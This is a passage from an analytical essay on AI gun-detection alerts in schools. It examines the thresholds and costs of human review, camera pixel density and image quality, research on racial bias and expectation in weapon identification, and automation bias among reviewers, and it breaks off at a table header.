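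In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had people work with an automated alarm to watch a system for abnormal states. The information available to the person and the alarm was independent, partly independent or dependent. The more it overlapped, the worse the two together distinguished abnormal states from normal ones. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially with greater overlap, and Elvers and Elrif thought greater overlap was more typical of real life.

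A reviewer with independent evidence may still add little. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best sensitivity (d′) that a person and an alert can reach together when their information does not overlap and the person weighs both correctly. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the machine has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, the pair can reach only 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. These figures are also optimistic for a reviewer who sees only alerts, because the model assumes that the person also examines cases the machine did not flag.

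### Setting the threshold lower because someone will check

ZeroEyes tunes its software to prioritize detection and leaves the false alarms to analysts. This is a sensible use of analysts, but some of the false alarms they remove would not occur if the software were tuned to work without them.

Lowering a detection threshold can sharply increase false alarms. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes two systems that are equally good at telling defective items from intact ones (d′ = 2.3). The first flags 87 percent of defective items and 13 percent of intact ones. The second, set to avoid misses, flags 99.6 percent of defective items but also 65 percent of intact ones. As a result, the share of flagged items that are defective falls from 82 to 51 percent. These figures imply that about two fifths of all the items were defective. If defective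 items were as rare as threats in a school, nearly all of the second system's flags would be false alarms.

The effect of review therefore depends on what the vendor would have done without it. Without reviewers, the vendor in the worked example might have set a threshold high enough to cut false alarms tenfold. On the same bell-curve model, police would then go to about 100 false alarms and 1.7 real guns. With the low threshold and the very good reviewer, they go to fewer false alarms (20) and more real guns (1.9). Compared with the higher threshold, review spares the school about 80 false dispatches, even though the reviewer will have logged 978 cancelled false alarms.

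The weak reviewer's log will show 788, which still looks like a success. But police now respond to 210 false alarms and 1.3 guns. If the vendor had kept the higher threshold and hired no reviewer, police would have responded to fewer false alarms and more guns.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modeled an alarm and its operator as two observers with partly overlapping information. Their examples were automated factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an alarm prompts an operator to examine the data and confirm or reject the warning. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the best balance of hits and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold would not get the best performance from the alarm and operator together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the operator responds to alarms.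 They expected large gains from setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, summarize Sorkin and Woods as finding that a person and an alarm together may outperform the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. This finding weighs against always lowering the alarm threshold when a person is there to check.

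Wickens and Colcombe's experiments offer some support for a low threshold. Student pilots watched for air traffic conflicts while doing a separate tracking task, and they did better with an alert that produced four false alerts for every miss than with one that produced equal numbers of each. But 46 of every 80 aircraft events were real conflicts, so lowering the threshold added only six false alerts, from 10 to 16. Lowering it on a school's cameras, where real threats are much rarer, could add thousands.

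The reviewer's rates also change with the threshold. Edakoth and colleagues found that in face matching, the false matches that survive a stricter setting are harder for people to catch. If gun alerts behave the same way, a lower threshold makes reviewers look more accurate because it gives them more easy false alarms to cancel. Reviewers' skill may also change over time. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that Sorkin and Woods took the person's ability as given, as the worked example does, and ask how people keep that ability once machines take over the routine checking.

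### When is an alert worth a dispatch?

Precision of 9 percent could be excellent or terrible, depending on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Let p now be the probability that a particular alert shows a real threat, C_FA the harm done by a false dispatch, and C_miss the harm done by not sending police to a real threat. Sending them does an average harm of (1 − p) × C_FA, and not sending them does an average harm of p × C_miss. Dispatching is therefore the better choice when

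p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

Someone who dispatches at a 1 percent probability that a threat is real treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting on the very good reviewer's confirmations makes sense if a miss is at least 10.5 times as bad. For the weak reviewer's confirmations, the threshold is about 156 times.

Meyer and Kuchar give an equivalent rule for how strong the evidence must be. If 2 in 1,000 alerts involve a gun and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer should confirm an alert only if the picture is at least about five times as likely to come from a gun as from something harmless.

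C_miss is easy to overestimate because it covers only the harm that a dispatch would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm the gun does. The Antioch shooter fired ten shots in 17 seconds, according to Undark, so police sent when he drew the gun would almost certainly have arrived after the last shot. C_FA also varies, since one officer walking over to a picnic table does far less harm than eight running up with guns drawn.

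Compared with sending police to every alert, review is worthwhile when

false dispatches avoided × C_FA > real threats cancelled × C_miss + cost of staff time + harm from delay

On average, the very good reviewer avoids 978 false dispatches and cancels 0.1 alerts about real guns. The weak reviewer avoids 788 false dispatches and cancels 0.66 alerts about real guns. Ignoring time and delay, the very good reviewer is worth having if a miss is less than about 9,800 times as bad as a false alarm, and the weak reviewer is worth having if a miss is less than about 1,200 times as bad.

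A school could also ignore the detector altogether, and review has to beat that option too. This table gives the total harm from the 1,000 alerts, counting each false dispatch as 1 and leaving out staff time and delay:

| | Miss 99 times as bad | Miss 1,000 times as bad | Miss 10,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch on every alert | 998 | 998 | 998 |
| Very good reviewer | 30 | 120 | 1,020 |
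| Weak reviewer | 275 | 870 | 6,810 |
| Ignore every alert | 198 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, using the weak reviewer is much better than sending police to every alert, but switching the detector off would be better still. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, sending police to every alert is slightly better than using even the very good reviewer. However, this assumes that officers would answer the nine-hundredth false alarm as promptly as the first, and in practice they would respond more slowly.

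If wrongly cancelling an alert for a real gun is 1,000 times as bad as a false dispatch, the very good reviewer's net benefit over 1,000 alerts is equivalent to avoiding 878 false dispatches, before counting staff time and delay. Review therefore remains worthwhile unless staff time and delay together outweigh 0.88 of a false dispatch per alert. For the weak reviewer, the limit is 0.13. The school pays for staff time on all 1,000 alerts, but delay matters mainly for the real guns that the reviewer confirms. With the very good reviewer, delay would do as much harm as the wrongly cancelled alerts if dispatching after the review prevented about 5 percent less harm than dispatching immediately.

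## What can a person make out in grainy footage?

The very good reviewer in the worked example confirms 95 percent of real guns and only 2 percent of harmless objects. Nobody can do that unless guns and harmless objects look different in the picture. A camera that covers a whole parking lot may put so few pixels on a student's hand that a pistol and a phone look like the same dark smudge, and training will not help a reviewer tell them apart.

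### Counting the pixels on a gun

Security engineers measure detail by pixel density, the number of pixels that cover one meter of the scene at the object's distance. A standard high-definition picture is 1,920 pixels wide. If the camera's view is 7.7 meters wide where the student is standing, the density is 250 pixels per meter. A 20-centimeter pistol seen from the side then spans 50 pixels, or 25 at twice the distance.

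The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), an electrical standards body, defines seven levels of pixel density in its current guidelines for planning camera systems, *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025). The descriptions below come from a white paper by the camera maker Axis, *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2026). The last two columns are geometric calculations for a 20-centimeter pistol and a high-definition camera with a 90-degree lens.

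| Level | Pixels per meter | What a viewer can make out | Pixels along the pistol | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | Whether an object is moving | 4 | 48 m |
| Outline | 40 | Its outline and direction | 8 | 24 m |
| Discern | 80 | Whether it is a person, vehicle or animal | 16 | 12 m |
| Perceive | 125 | Objects and movements, but no personal characteristics | 25 | 7.7 m |
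| Characterize | 250 | Type of person, gait and behavior | 50 | 3.8 m |
| Validate | 500 | Whether this is a known person | 100 | 1.9 m |
| Scrutinize | 1,500 | Identity, with high certainty | 300 | 0.6 m |

A 4K camera has twice as many pixels across, which doubles the distances. A 30-degree lens nearly quadruples them but covers a much narrower area.

None of these descriptions mentions an object in somebody's hand. The IEC has a separate advisory table for some "non-human" objects, but the seven levels are based on the width of a human face, which Axis takes to be 16 centimeters. A pistol is slightly longer than that, but the parts that distinguish it from a cordless drill or a folded umbrella are much smaller. A barrel 3 centimeters thick covers about 4 pixels at the "perceive" level and 7 or 8 at "characterize". Little of the gun's shape is visible at the lower levels, but I can't estimate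 how well people would recognize it without tests.

Until October 2025, the same standard labeled 250 pixels per meter "identification", 125 "recognition" and 63 "observation", according to Axis' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2014* (2026). At 63 pixels per meter, a pistol spans about 12 pixels. Meissner, who led the revision, explains in *IEC 62676-4 newly released, including application guidelines* that it dropped these labels because they were based on the assumption that viewers could identify anyone whose body filled the height of an analog television picture. The old edition also didn't account for low light, noise or compression. The new edition rates 250 pixels per meter, once considered enough to identify someone "beyond reasonable doubt", as enough to show only what type of person is in the picture, and identification now takes six times that density. The old labels are still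 in use, including as presets in Axis' planning tool, so a district may believe its cameras show more than they do.

Gun-detection vendors state their requirements differently. ZeroEyes' rule of thumb is that the object should fill at least 0.1 percent of the frame. In high definition, the box around a pistol 20 centimeters long and 13 high reaches that size at about 280 pixels per meter, which the camera in the table provides only within 3.4 meters. The box around a rifle 90 centimeters long and 20 high reaches it at about 107 pixels per meter, or 9 meters away.

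Athena Security (2023), another vendor, specifies "100 on target", at least 140 lux of light and 8 frames a second. If "100 on target" means 100 pixels along the length of a pistol, the density is 500 pixels per meter. If it means 100 pixels in all, the gun occupies a patch about 10 pixels square, at roughly 62 pixels per meter. A reviewer could probably recognize a pistol at the higher density but would be very unlikely to at the lower one, so a buyer would need to ask which is meant.

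Both vendors' figures describe what the software needs, which may be less than a person needs. Meissner reports that 20 pixels per meter is enough for many programs to raise an alarm about a moving object, but not to identify it. In a thesis on police use of CCTV, Tsifouti compared people recognizing faces with software that recognized faces or detected people, and found that compression affected the human viewers more than the software. If gun detection works the same way, some alerts will show a picture that was good enough for the detector but is too poor for the reviewer, who will have little evidence beyond the box the software drew.

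### Darkness, blur, compression and angle

Even 50 pixels across a gun may not be enough if the image is blurred or grainy. In dim light, a camera can lengthen each exposure, which blurs anything that moves, or amplify the signal, which adds grain. If a hand holding a pistol moves at 2 meters a second during an exposure of one thirtieth of a second, it travels almost 7 centimeters, a third of the pistol's length. At 250 pixels per meter, that leaves a blur about 17 pixels long. Many cameras also switch to infrared at night and record in black and white, so the reviewer loses the color that might distinguish a snack bag from a gun.

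The Kenwood alert came more than half an hour after sunset, and Omnilert partly blamed the lighting. The Parkville false alarm came around sunset. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but a district could easily check whether its false alarms cluster after dark.

Compression removes more detail. *Effects of image compression on sensor performance* describes networks that compress images 50- to 100-fold or more to save bandwidth, and warns that the resulting artifacts may make it harder for people to detect or identify targets. Common video formats divide the picture into small blocks, simplify the fine texture in each, and store many frames only as changes from other frames. A small dark object against dark clothing has little contrast, so compression can erase its edges while the rest of the scene still looks sharp.

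How large a pistol looks also depends on its angle to the camera. From the side, its full 20 centimeters are visible, but if the barrel points 30 degrees away from the line to the camera, it looks half as long. Pointed straight at the camera, it looks only about 3 centimeters wide, or 8 pixels at the "characterize" level. Many harmless objects look the same end-on.

### Why zooming in doesn't help much

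Enlarging a frame adds no information about what the camera recorded. When software stretches a 25-pixel object to 250 pixels, it calculates the extra pixels from their neighbors. If a pistol and a phone would both have produced the original 25 pixels, they would both produce the same enlargement. AI tools that "enhance" a picture can add crisp edges, but they base those edges on patterns in other pictures, so they might add a trigger guard to a bag of chips.

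Enlarging a frame does help when the screen is too small for the viewer to make out its pixels. On a phone held upright, a full high-definition frame is about 7 centimeters wide and a 50-pixel pistol is less than 2 millimeters long, so the Kenwood principal had good reason to zoom in on hers. Axis cautions that what a viewer can make out depends heavily on the display's resolution.

An operator who controls a live camera can zoom with the lens, which adds information by putting more pixels on the object, but a reviewer working from a saved still cannot. In *Can CCTV Reliably Detect Gun Crime?*, Darker, Gale and colleagues describe a British operator who noticed a gun-shaped object wrapped in a black bin liner and zoomed in to confirm the suspicion.

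Several frames of video can show more than one still. Random grain differs from frame to frame, so averaging four frames of a motionless object halves it, and small shifts between frames can reveal edges that fell between pixels in any one of them. Movement also helps identify an object, because a bag crumples and a musician eventually raises the clarinet to his mouth. In another case from the same survey, boys in a park passed around what looked like a small machine gun. Darker and colleagues thought it was probably a plastic imitation because the boys handled it so easily, a sign of its weight that no still frame could have shown.

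However, more frames from one camera cannot correct a bad angle if neither the person nor the object turns. A second camera can correct it, provided that the reviewer can find the right camera and the right moment. An object that looks like a rifle barrel from the front may plainly be an umbrella from the side.

### Tests of people looking for guns

The most direct experiments come from Loughborough University in England, where researchers studied how people spot guns on CCTV in order to automate the task. In *Exploring Essential Skills of CCTV Operators*, Blechko, Darker and Gale showed eight university staff 288 staged clips of twelve men. The men carried a gun in 72 clips and a matched harmless object, such as a two-liter bottle, in the other 216. The object was in plain view in half the clips and hidden in the other half. After each clip, the observers rated whether the man was carrying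 a gun.

Unsurprisingly, the observers scored more hits and fewer false alarms when they could see the object. The paper gives no percentages, so we can't use it for the reviewer's rates in the worked example. Observers who were better at reading facial expressions also did better with visible guns, but not with hidden ones. That is odd, since a nervous face should matter most when the gun is hidden. It may be chance, as there were only four people in each group. Blechko and colleagues call the work a small pilot that needs repeating with real CCTV images.

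In *CCTV as an automated sensor for firearms detection*, Darker, Gale and Blechko (2008) later measured how well professional operators detected visible and hidden guns and which parts of the picture they searched. They concluded that operators can detect firearms on CCTV but can keep up with only a limited amount of footage. This supports using software to choose what operators look at. It is weaker evidence about how they would judge alerts, because alerts contain far more lookalikes than ordinary footage.

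Blechko, Darker and Gale (2008), in *Skills in detecting gun carrying from CCTV*, asked trained operators and lay people to judge who was carrying a hidden gun. The more anxious carrying a gun made someone, the more often observers said that person was armed. But the carrier's anxiety had no relation to the observers' sensitivity (d′), which is their ability to tell armed people from unarmed ones. Nervous behavior seems only to have lowered their criterion, the amount of evidence they needed before saying someone was armed. A school reviewer who cannot make out an object might also rely on nervous behavior, which can have many causes in a teenager.

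Experience on the job may not teach operators much about guns either. Darker and colleagues surveyed four British control rooms in 2005 and 2006 and found little formal training in spotting suspicious behavior. A 30-hour licensing course included one hour on it. Only two of the eight operators the researchers interviewed had ever spotted a gun crime in progress themselves. They had spotted five incidents between them, and at least two of those seem to have involved BB guns or plastic imitations.

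Two American studies came closer to finding how many pixels a person needs than the Loughborough experiments, which were not designed to measure that. Dumke, Ford and Stange (2011), in *The effects of scene characteristics, resolution, and compression*, tested how those three factors affect people's ability to recognize objects in video, because police and other emergency services had little guidance on the video quality they needed. Dumke (2013), in *Visual acuity and task-based video quality in public safety applications*, asked people to choose which object they saw in video of varying quality, and compared their performance with the smallest letters they could reliably read on an eye chart. A school could run a similar test cheaply by holding an eye chart where students gather and asking the reviewer to read it through the camera.

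Tests with faces give some sense of how much accuracy can fall when footage is poor. When people tried to match strangers in footage of a mock bank raid to clear photographs, accuracy ranged from 29 percent, with CCTV images, to 64 percent. In a separate experiment with poor security video, police officers experienced in forensic identification did as badly as everyone else who didn't know the people filmed. Telling one stranger from another is a finer judgment than telling a gun from a clarinet, so these percentages don't transfer to gun alerts. The police officers' results are still a reason to doubt that a police background makes up for a bad picture.

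No published study appears to measure how accurately professional reviewers judge real alerts from a gun detector. In recent work with police, *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses AI to analyze day and night video from patrol robots. The researchers tested the software against a benchmark and interviewed nine professionals, who said it reduced their workload but worried about false alarms. The interviews did not measure how often the professionals would have caught the tool's mistakes.

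Vendors could measure at what image size and light level their own analysts begin to guess. Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007) described a proposal from the Home Office Scientific Development Branch, a British government laboratory, to insert threat images into live CCTV at random during a normal shift and record whether operators responded. Airports already did this with X-ray scanners. A gun-detection company could similarly mix staged alerts into its analysts' queue, showing pistols and harmless lookalikes at 25, 50 and 100 pixels, in daylight and after dark.

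## Do race, clothing and expectation change what reviewers see?

A reviewer has to confirm or cancel an alert even when the pixels don't show whether the object is a pistol or a phone, and their expectations then affect the decision more than they would with a clear picture. Suppose one reviewer believes that 1 percent of alerts show a real gun and another believes that 10 percent do. If they see a sharp picture that a gun is 10,000 times as likely as anything else to produce, each multiplies their starting odds by 10,000, and both end up at least 99 percent sure that it is a gun. If they see a smudge that a gun is only twice as likely to produce, the first should be about 2 percent sure and the second about 18 percent.

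Knowing that nearly all alerts are harmless helps a reviewer judge blurry images. But if a reviewer expects guns more readily from Black students, police will go more often to Black students who are holding phones. Psychologists have run many experiments on how expectations affect such judgments since about 2000, mostly on race and mostly with people pressing buttons in a laboratory.

### Faces before objects

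In 2001 the psychologist Keith Payne introduced the weapon identification task. A Black or white face appears briefly on a screen, followed by a gun or a hand tool, and the participant identifies the object. Without a deadline, participants recognized guns faster after a Black face than after a white one. When they had to answer within half a second, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face.

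Payne, Lambert and Jacoby (2002), in *Best laid plans*, found that hurrying people strengthened the influence of stereotypes because it made them worse at telling the objects apart. Calling attention to race also increased the bias, even when participants were trying not to let race influence them. A company that only told its reviewers to disregard race might therefore make them more biased.

*Stereotypic Vision* (Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2005 experiment in which Payne and two colleagues had people answer twice. Participants saw the object for 200 milliseconds and had half a second to answer, then answered again with no time limit. Their hurried answers were biased, but their second answers were almost perfect, and the few remaining errors had nothing to do with the face. Apparently they had seen the tool correctly and pressed the wrong button. If all racial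 bias worked this way, a few extra seconds would correct it.

However, Payne's objects were large and stood against a plain background. *Seeing black* (Eberhardt, Goff and colleagues, 2004) used much less clear pictures. In one of its five studies, 41 white male students were shown Black faces, white faces or abstract shapes for 30 milliseconds each, too briefly to notice them. The students then watched a blurred object come into focus over 41 frames and signaled when they could identify it. Those who had been shown Black faces needed far fewer frames to recognize a gun or a knife than those who had been shown white faces, according to Stanford Magazine's *A Hard Look at How We See Race*. The faces made little difference to how soon they recognized staplers or books.

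Blurred objects are closer to what someone reviewing alerts sees, but this result doesn't show that anyone mistook a stapler for a gun. The images did show weapons, so recognizing them sooner was an improvement. The students also decided when to answer, and those who had seen Black faces may have been more willing to guess "gun" at the same level of blur.

This priming experiment has held up fairly well, though many others in psychology have failed to replicate. In *The Weapons Identification Task*, Rivers (2017) estimated how much publication bias had distorted the research on Payne's task, calculated how many participants a reliable test would need, and found the effect again in a new experiment. Laukenmann, in a dissertation on the task, also calls the effect reliably replicated, but says that researchers still disagree about its cause.

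### Police and civilians in the shooter task

Joshua Correll and his colleagues developed a task that looks more like a camera scene. Photographs of parking lots, apartment buildings and other places appear on a screen, then a Black or white man appears in one of them, holding a gun or something harmless such as a wallet. The participant presses "shoot" or "don't shoot". The object takes up about 0.2 percent of the visual field, not much more than ZeroEyes' rule of thumb of 0.1 percent of the frame.

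*Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) tested 237 police officers and 127 civilians, who had 850 milliseconds to answer. Each cell below gives the result for Black men first, then white men.

| | Denver officers | Officers from 14 states | Denver civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 124 | 113 | 127 |
| Time to shoot an armed man (ms) | 560 / 572 | 552 / 560 | 568 / 578 |
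| Time to press "don't shoot" for an unarmed man (ms) | 653 / 637 | 648 / 635 | 663 / 649 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.54 / 3.50 | 3.42 / 3.43 | 3.12 / 3.24 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.03 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | −0.09 / −0.03 |

All three groups were slower when the man didn't fit the stereotype (Black and unarmed, or white and armed). The delays were 8 to 16 milliseconds, which would not matter to a reviewer with several seconds to decide.

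The criterion, or how much evidence participants need before shooting, matters more because it determines whom they shoot. Civilians needed less evidence to shoot a Black man than a white man. Denver officers showed the same tendency, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and officers from other states showed no such difference. Correll and colleagues concluded that police show no bias in their final decisions, which seems slightly too strong for the Denver officers.

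Participants made errors on fewer than 5 percent of trials, which left little to measure, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 31 officers and 45 civilians and cut the deadline to 630 milliseconds. Errors rose to 16 percent. Civilians again used a lower criterion for Black men (−0.30) than for white men (−0.19). Officers again showed no significant difference, though their sample was small.

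In *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, Pleskac and colleagues report that across earlier studies, racial bias appears more reliably in errors when people have 630 milliseconds to decide whether to shoot. When they have 850 milliseconds, it tends to appear in response times instead. On that evidence, a reviewer with several seconds and a clear picture might hesitate longer over some students but would seldom make a biased decision.

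### Is the bias in seeing or in deciding?

The error rates from an experiment in *Stereotypic Vision* show how bias can affect the criterion without affecting sensitivity. Thirty-nine students who were not Black shot 16.4 percent of the unarmed Black men and 12.6 percent of the unarmed white men. They failed to shoot 9.2 percent of the armed Black men and 12.0 percent of the armed white men. Applying the formulas for d′ and c to these averages gives a d′ of 2.30 for Black men and 2.32 for white men, and a criterion of about −0.17 for Black men and −0.01 for white men. The students were almost equally good at telling guns from harmless objects whether the man was Black or white, but they needed less evidence to shoot a Black man.

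A shift of this size could matter even for an accurate reviewer. The very good reviewer in the worked example wrongly confirms 2 percent of harmless alerts. If that reviewer lowered the criterion by 0.16 for Black students, the rate for those students would rise to 2.9 percent. Out of 1,000 harmless alerts in each group, police would go to 29 Black students and 20 white students. The reviewer would also miss slightly fewer real guns carried by Black students. Nobody has shown that professional reviewers have a bias of this size, and the police results suggest that training may make it smaller.

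We can't tell from a difference in the criterion, c, whether a person saw something different or responded differently. Suppose, in the bell-curve model, that every object looks a little more gun-like in a Black man's hand, whether or not it is a gun. Both curves move the same distance toward "gun", so the gap between them, d′, stays the same. An observer who keeps the same cutoff will say "gun" more often, and the calculated criterion will be lower, even though only the object's appearance changed.

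More time to respond might help people who see the phone correctly but press the wrong button, while a better look at the object might help those who actually see it as a gun.

Correll and his colleagues tried to separate the two by repeating Payne's second-chance experiment with their more complicated scenes. Fifty-four participants saw each man for 175 milliseconds before another picture covered him. They answered within 630 milliseconds and then answered again with no time limit. The second answers were more accurate overall but still biased. Participants shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men, and they more often failed to shoot an armed man when he was white than when he was Black.

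Correll and colleagues take this as evidence that people had misperceived the object. Some may have just stuck to their first answers, but Payne's participants could have done so too, and they corrected nearly all their errors. The results more likely differ because Payne's objects were large and clear, leaving little ambiguity for a stereotype to resolve.

In Correll and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, participants also answered before looking directly at the object, especially when the man was Black. When they decided, their gaze was on average 2.1 degrees from the object if the man was Black and 1.6 degrees if he was white. Vision is sharpest within about 1 degree of the center of gaze, so participants had a blurrier view of the object when the man was Black. The researchers had not predicted this overall difference and were cautious about interpreting it. Omnilert gives its reviewers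 a magnified view of the object, which should reduce this problem by directing their eyes to the right place.

### Studies that found a different pattern

Other studies have found bias mainly in decisions about armed people. In *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, about 440 police officers and civilians did the shooter task with Arab and white men as targets. They made fewer errors and answered faster when an armed man was Arab than when he was white. Both effects were small, about a quarter and a third of a standard deviation.

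*Pulling away from the trigger*, which had a large sample, also found that participants were more likely to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, but found no racial difference for unarmed men. The researchers suggest that asking participants about race before the task may have made them more careful with unarmed men.

If alert reviewers followed this pattern, the main result would be missed guns, because they would be more likely to cancel an alert about a white student who had a gun. A district that looked only for extra false alarms about Black students would not find the problem.

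James, James and Vila (2016), however, reported a "reverse racism effect", in which police officers were more hesitant to shoot Black suspects than white ones. Together, these studies make it plausible that race affects some judgments of ambiguous objects, but we can't use them to predict the size, or even the direction, of the effect for a particular team of reviewers.

### What practice changes

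Practice can reduce bias in decisions, at least for a while. In the third experiment in *Across the Thin Blue Line*, 58 students did the shooter task twice on one day and twice again 48 hours later. On each day, their threshold for deciding to shoot was biased in the first round but showed no significant bias in the second. Practice didn't reduce the bias in response times.

Plant and colleagues (2004), in *Eliminating automatic racial bias*, found that bias disappeared after extensive practice on a task in which race was unrelated to who was armed, and that it was still absent 24 hours later. But practice did not remove the bias when race did predict who had a gun. Reviewers' experience on the job may therefore help or hurt, depending on the alerts they see. Players in the shooter task also learn after every trial whether they were right, while a reviewer who cancels an alert may never find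 out.

The evidence that police experience helps reviewers is mixed. Officers in the 2007 experiments distinguished guns from harmless objects better than civilians did, which gives some support to ZeroEyes' practice of hiring former officers. But among the officers from other states, the only kind of training associated with higher sensitivity was simulated building searches with live actors, and the correlation was weak (r = 0.20). Classroom, firing-range and video training made no measurable difference. Aveni (2008), in *The MMRMA Deadly Force Project*, found that officers' experience had little bearing on their apparent readiness to use deadly force in ambiguous situations.

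Officers who served in larger cities, or in places with more violent crime or more Black residents, showed more bias in their response times but not in their criterion. Correll and colleagues suggest that working in these places may reinforce the stereotype, and that training keeps the stereotype from affecting the final decision.

### What people hear before they look

A spoken description can change decisions far more than a face does. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, Taylor tested active police officers carrying laser guns in a firearms simulator. According to Forensic Magazine's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*, the officers heard one of three versions of a radio call about a possible trespass before they faced the suspect on a large screen. The suspect then pulled out a cellphone. Inlander's *Study: Cops with erroneous dispatch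 information more likely to shoot in error* reports that 62 percent of officers shot him when they had been told he might have a gun, compared with 6 percent when they had been told he appeared to be holding a phone. Taylor had 306 participants, or about 100 for each version if the groups were equal, so chance can't explain a gap that large.

The racial differences in the shooter task are only a few percentage points. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but Forepaugh (2020), in *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, studied the influence of both the suspect's race and the dispatch message in the same simulations. In that preliminary analysis, the threat described in the message mattered more than race.

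This evidence applies most directly to the officers who respond to a confirmed alert. Taylor's results suggest that the report of a person with a weapon could have been very dangerous if one of the Kenwood students had reached for a phone as the police ran up. The harm of a false dispatch (C_FA) therefore includes some chance that an officer will shoot a student, and that chance depends partly on what the reviewer's confirmation leads the officer to expect. Taylor quotes an estimate that Los Angeles County alone has 5 to 15 police shootings a year caused by "perception issues", also known as "cell phone shootings".

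Reviewers also receive a description before they decide, since every alert reports a possible gun. But they have a reason to doubt it that Taylor's officers lacked, because they know the software is often wrong. They are also in no danger, so they can look again.

### Clothing, posture and setting

Researchers have studied clothing much less than race. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography*, a review of studies that record the brain's electrical activity, describes an experiment by Fleming and colleagues with North American military cadets. The cadets fired faster and more accurately at armed Middle Eastern men in traditional Arabic clothing than at other armed men, but they were also more inclined to classify harmless objects in these men's hands as guns. In the review's description, these men differed from the others in both ethnicity and clothing, so it is hard to say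 which caused the bias.

This is still some of the most relevant evidence for the clarinet case, in which the boy wore camouflage and a tactical vest. A direct test would show reviewers the boy holding the clarinet in the same position, once in his costume and once in a sweatshirt.

Posture is a more reasonable cue than race because it is evidence about the object. People hold rifles to their shoulders but seldom hold clarinets there. Camouflage is weaker evidence and is nearly useless on a dress-up day, which an analyst in another state may not know about. The shooter task varies the men's poses and surroundings, mainly to stop players from predicting where the object will appear. The 2007 experiments did not compare one pose or place with another.

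A gun alert may also affect whom a reviewer looks at. In other studies in *Seeing black*, prompting police officers and students to think about crime drew their attention toward Black faces. An alert might similarly draw a reviewer's eye to a Black student in a group, though the box the software draws around the object should limit this.

### From the laboratory to the alert queue

A reviewer with a sharp picture and several seconds to look is in a much better position than someone playing the shooter game. Payne's second-chance experiment suggests that such a reviewer would correct most hasty mistakes. Professional training probably helps too, judging by the officers' results.

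These advantages shrink when the picture is poor. In Correll's second-chance experiment, unlimited time didn't remove the bias because the picture had gone and participants had nothing more to examine. A reviewer can study a saved still for as long as they like, but if the supposed pistol is 12 pixels long, extra time soon stops helping, and the poor image limits them much as the brief exposure limited Correll's participants. Any bias in alert review should therefore be strongest in dark, distant or heavily compressed images and weakest in clear ones, though none of these experiments tested that prediction on reviewers of camera alerts. The photographs in the shooter task were fairly sharp, so the task may understate how much stereotypes affect judgments of bad footage.

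Like a vendor, the 2007 game treated a missed threat as worse than a false alarm. Players lost 40 points for failing to shoot an armed man and 20 for shooting an unarmed one. ZeroEyes likewise forwards alerts when its analysts have "a fraction of a doubt." The game differs in that half the men were armed, while guns are rare among school alerts. Reviewers who expect almost every alert to be harmless may demand more evidence for everyone, but they could still demand less for some students than for others.

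### Testing the people who read the alerts

The inspector general found no bias in Omnilert's software, but that does not establish whether race influenced the monitoring staff who verified the Kenwood image or the principal who reported it. Even if a detector raised false alarms equally often for all students, police could go to Black students more often if reviewers cancelled fewer of the false alarms about them.

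A district could compare how often its reviewers wrongly confirm alerts about harmless objects for people of different races, but the pictures would also differ in light, distance and angle. Staged alerts would be a fairer test if actors of different races held the same objects in the same positions and light. Including some clips of real guns would also show whether reviewers miss guns more often when people of a particular race hold them.

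To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 2 and 2.9 percent in the earlier example, a vendor would need about 4,600 harmless clips each of Black and white actors, if each judgment were independent. Two years of Baltimore County's false alarms, about 8,800 by the students' lawyer's count, would be too few even if they were split evenly between the two groups and otherwise identical. Harder clips would allow a smaller test. If reviewers made errors as often as the students who shot 16.4 percent of unarmed Black men and 12.6 percent of unarmed white men, about 1,300 clips of each group would be enough.

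## Do reviewers correct the machine or agree with it?

Reviewers know before they look at the picture that the software has flagged a possible gun. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion instead of examining the evidence oneself. A reviewer with a strong automation bias would delay each alert and add a person's approval to it, but would catch few of the software's mistakes.

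Nobody appears to have published a test of people reviewing gun alerts. The closest evidence comes from face recognition, where a person checks whether two photographs matched by software show the same person, and from airport X-ray screening, where software draws frames around suspected explosives.

### The errors that good software leaves behind

Reviewers without any automation bias can still miss a machine's mistake because it is hard to see. Edakoth and colleagues measured this difficulty in a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, in which 801 untrained volunteers judged false matches from four commercial face-recognition algorithms. The weak reviewer's rates in the worked example come from these volunteers.

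Face-recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match when the score passes a threshold. The researchers started with about 9 million comparisons among passport-style photographs of some 2,000 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match one pair of strangers in 1,000, in 10,000, in 100,000 and in a million. These thresholds divided the false matches into three bands, and the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band. Each volunteer judged the nine pairs of strangers from one algorithm, mixed with three pairs that showed the same person.

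| How often the software wrongly matches strangers | False matches that volunteers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
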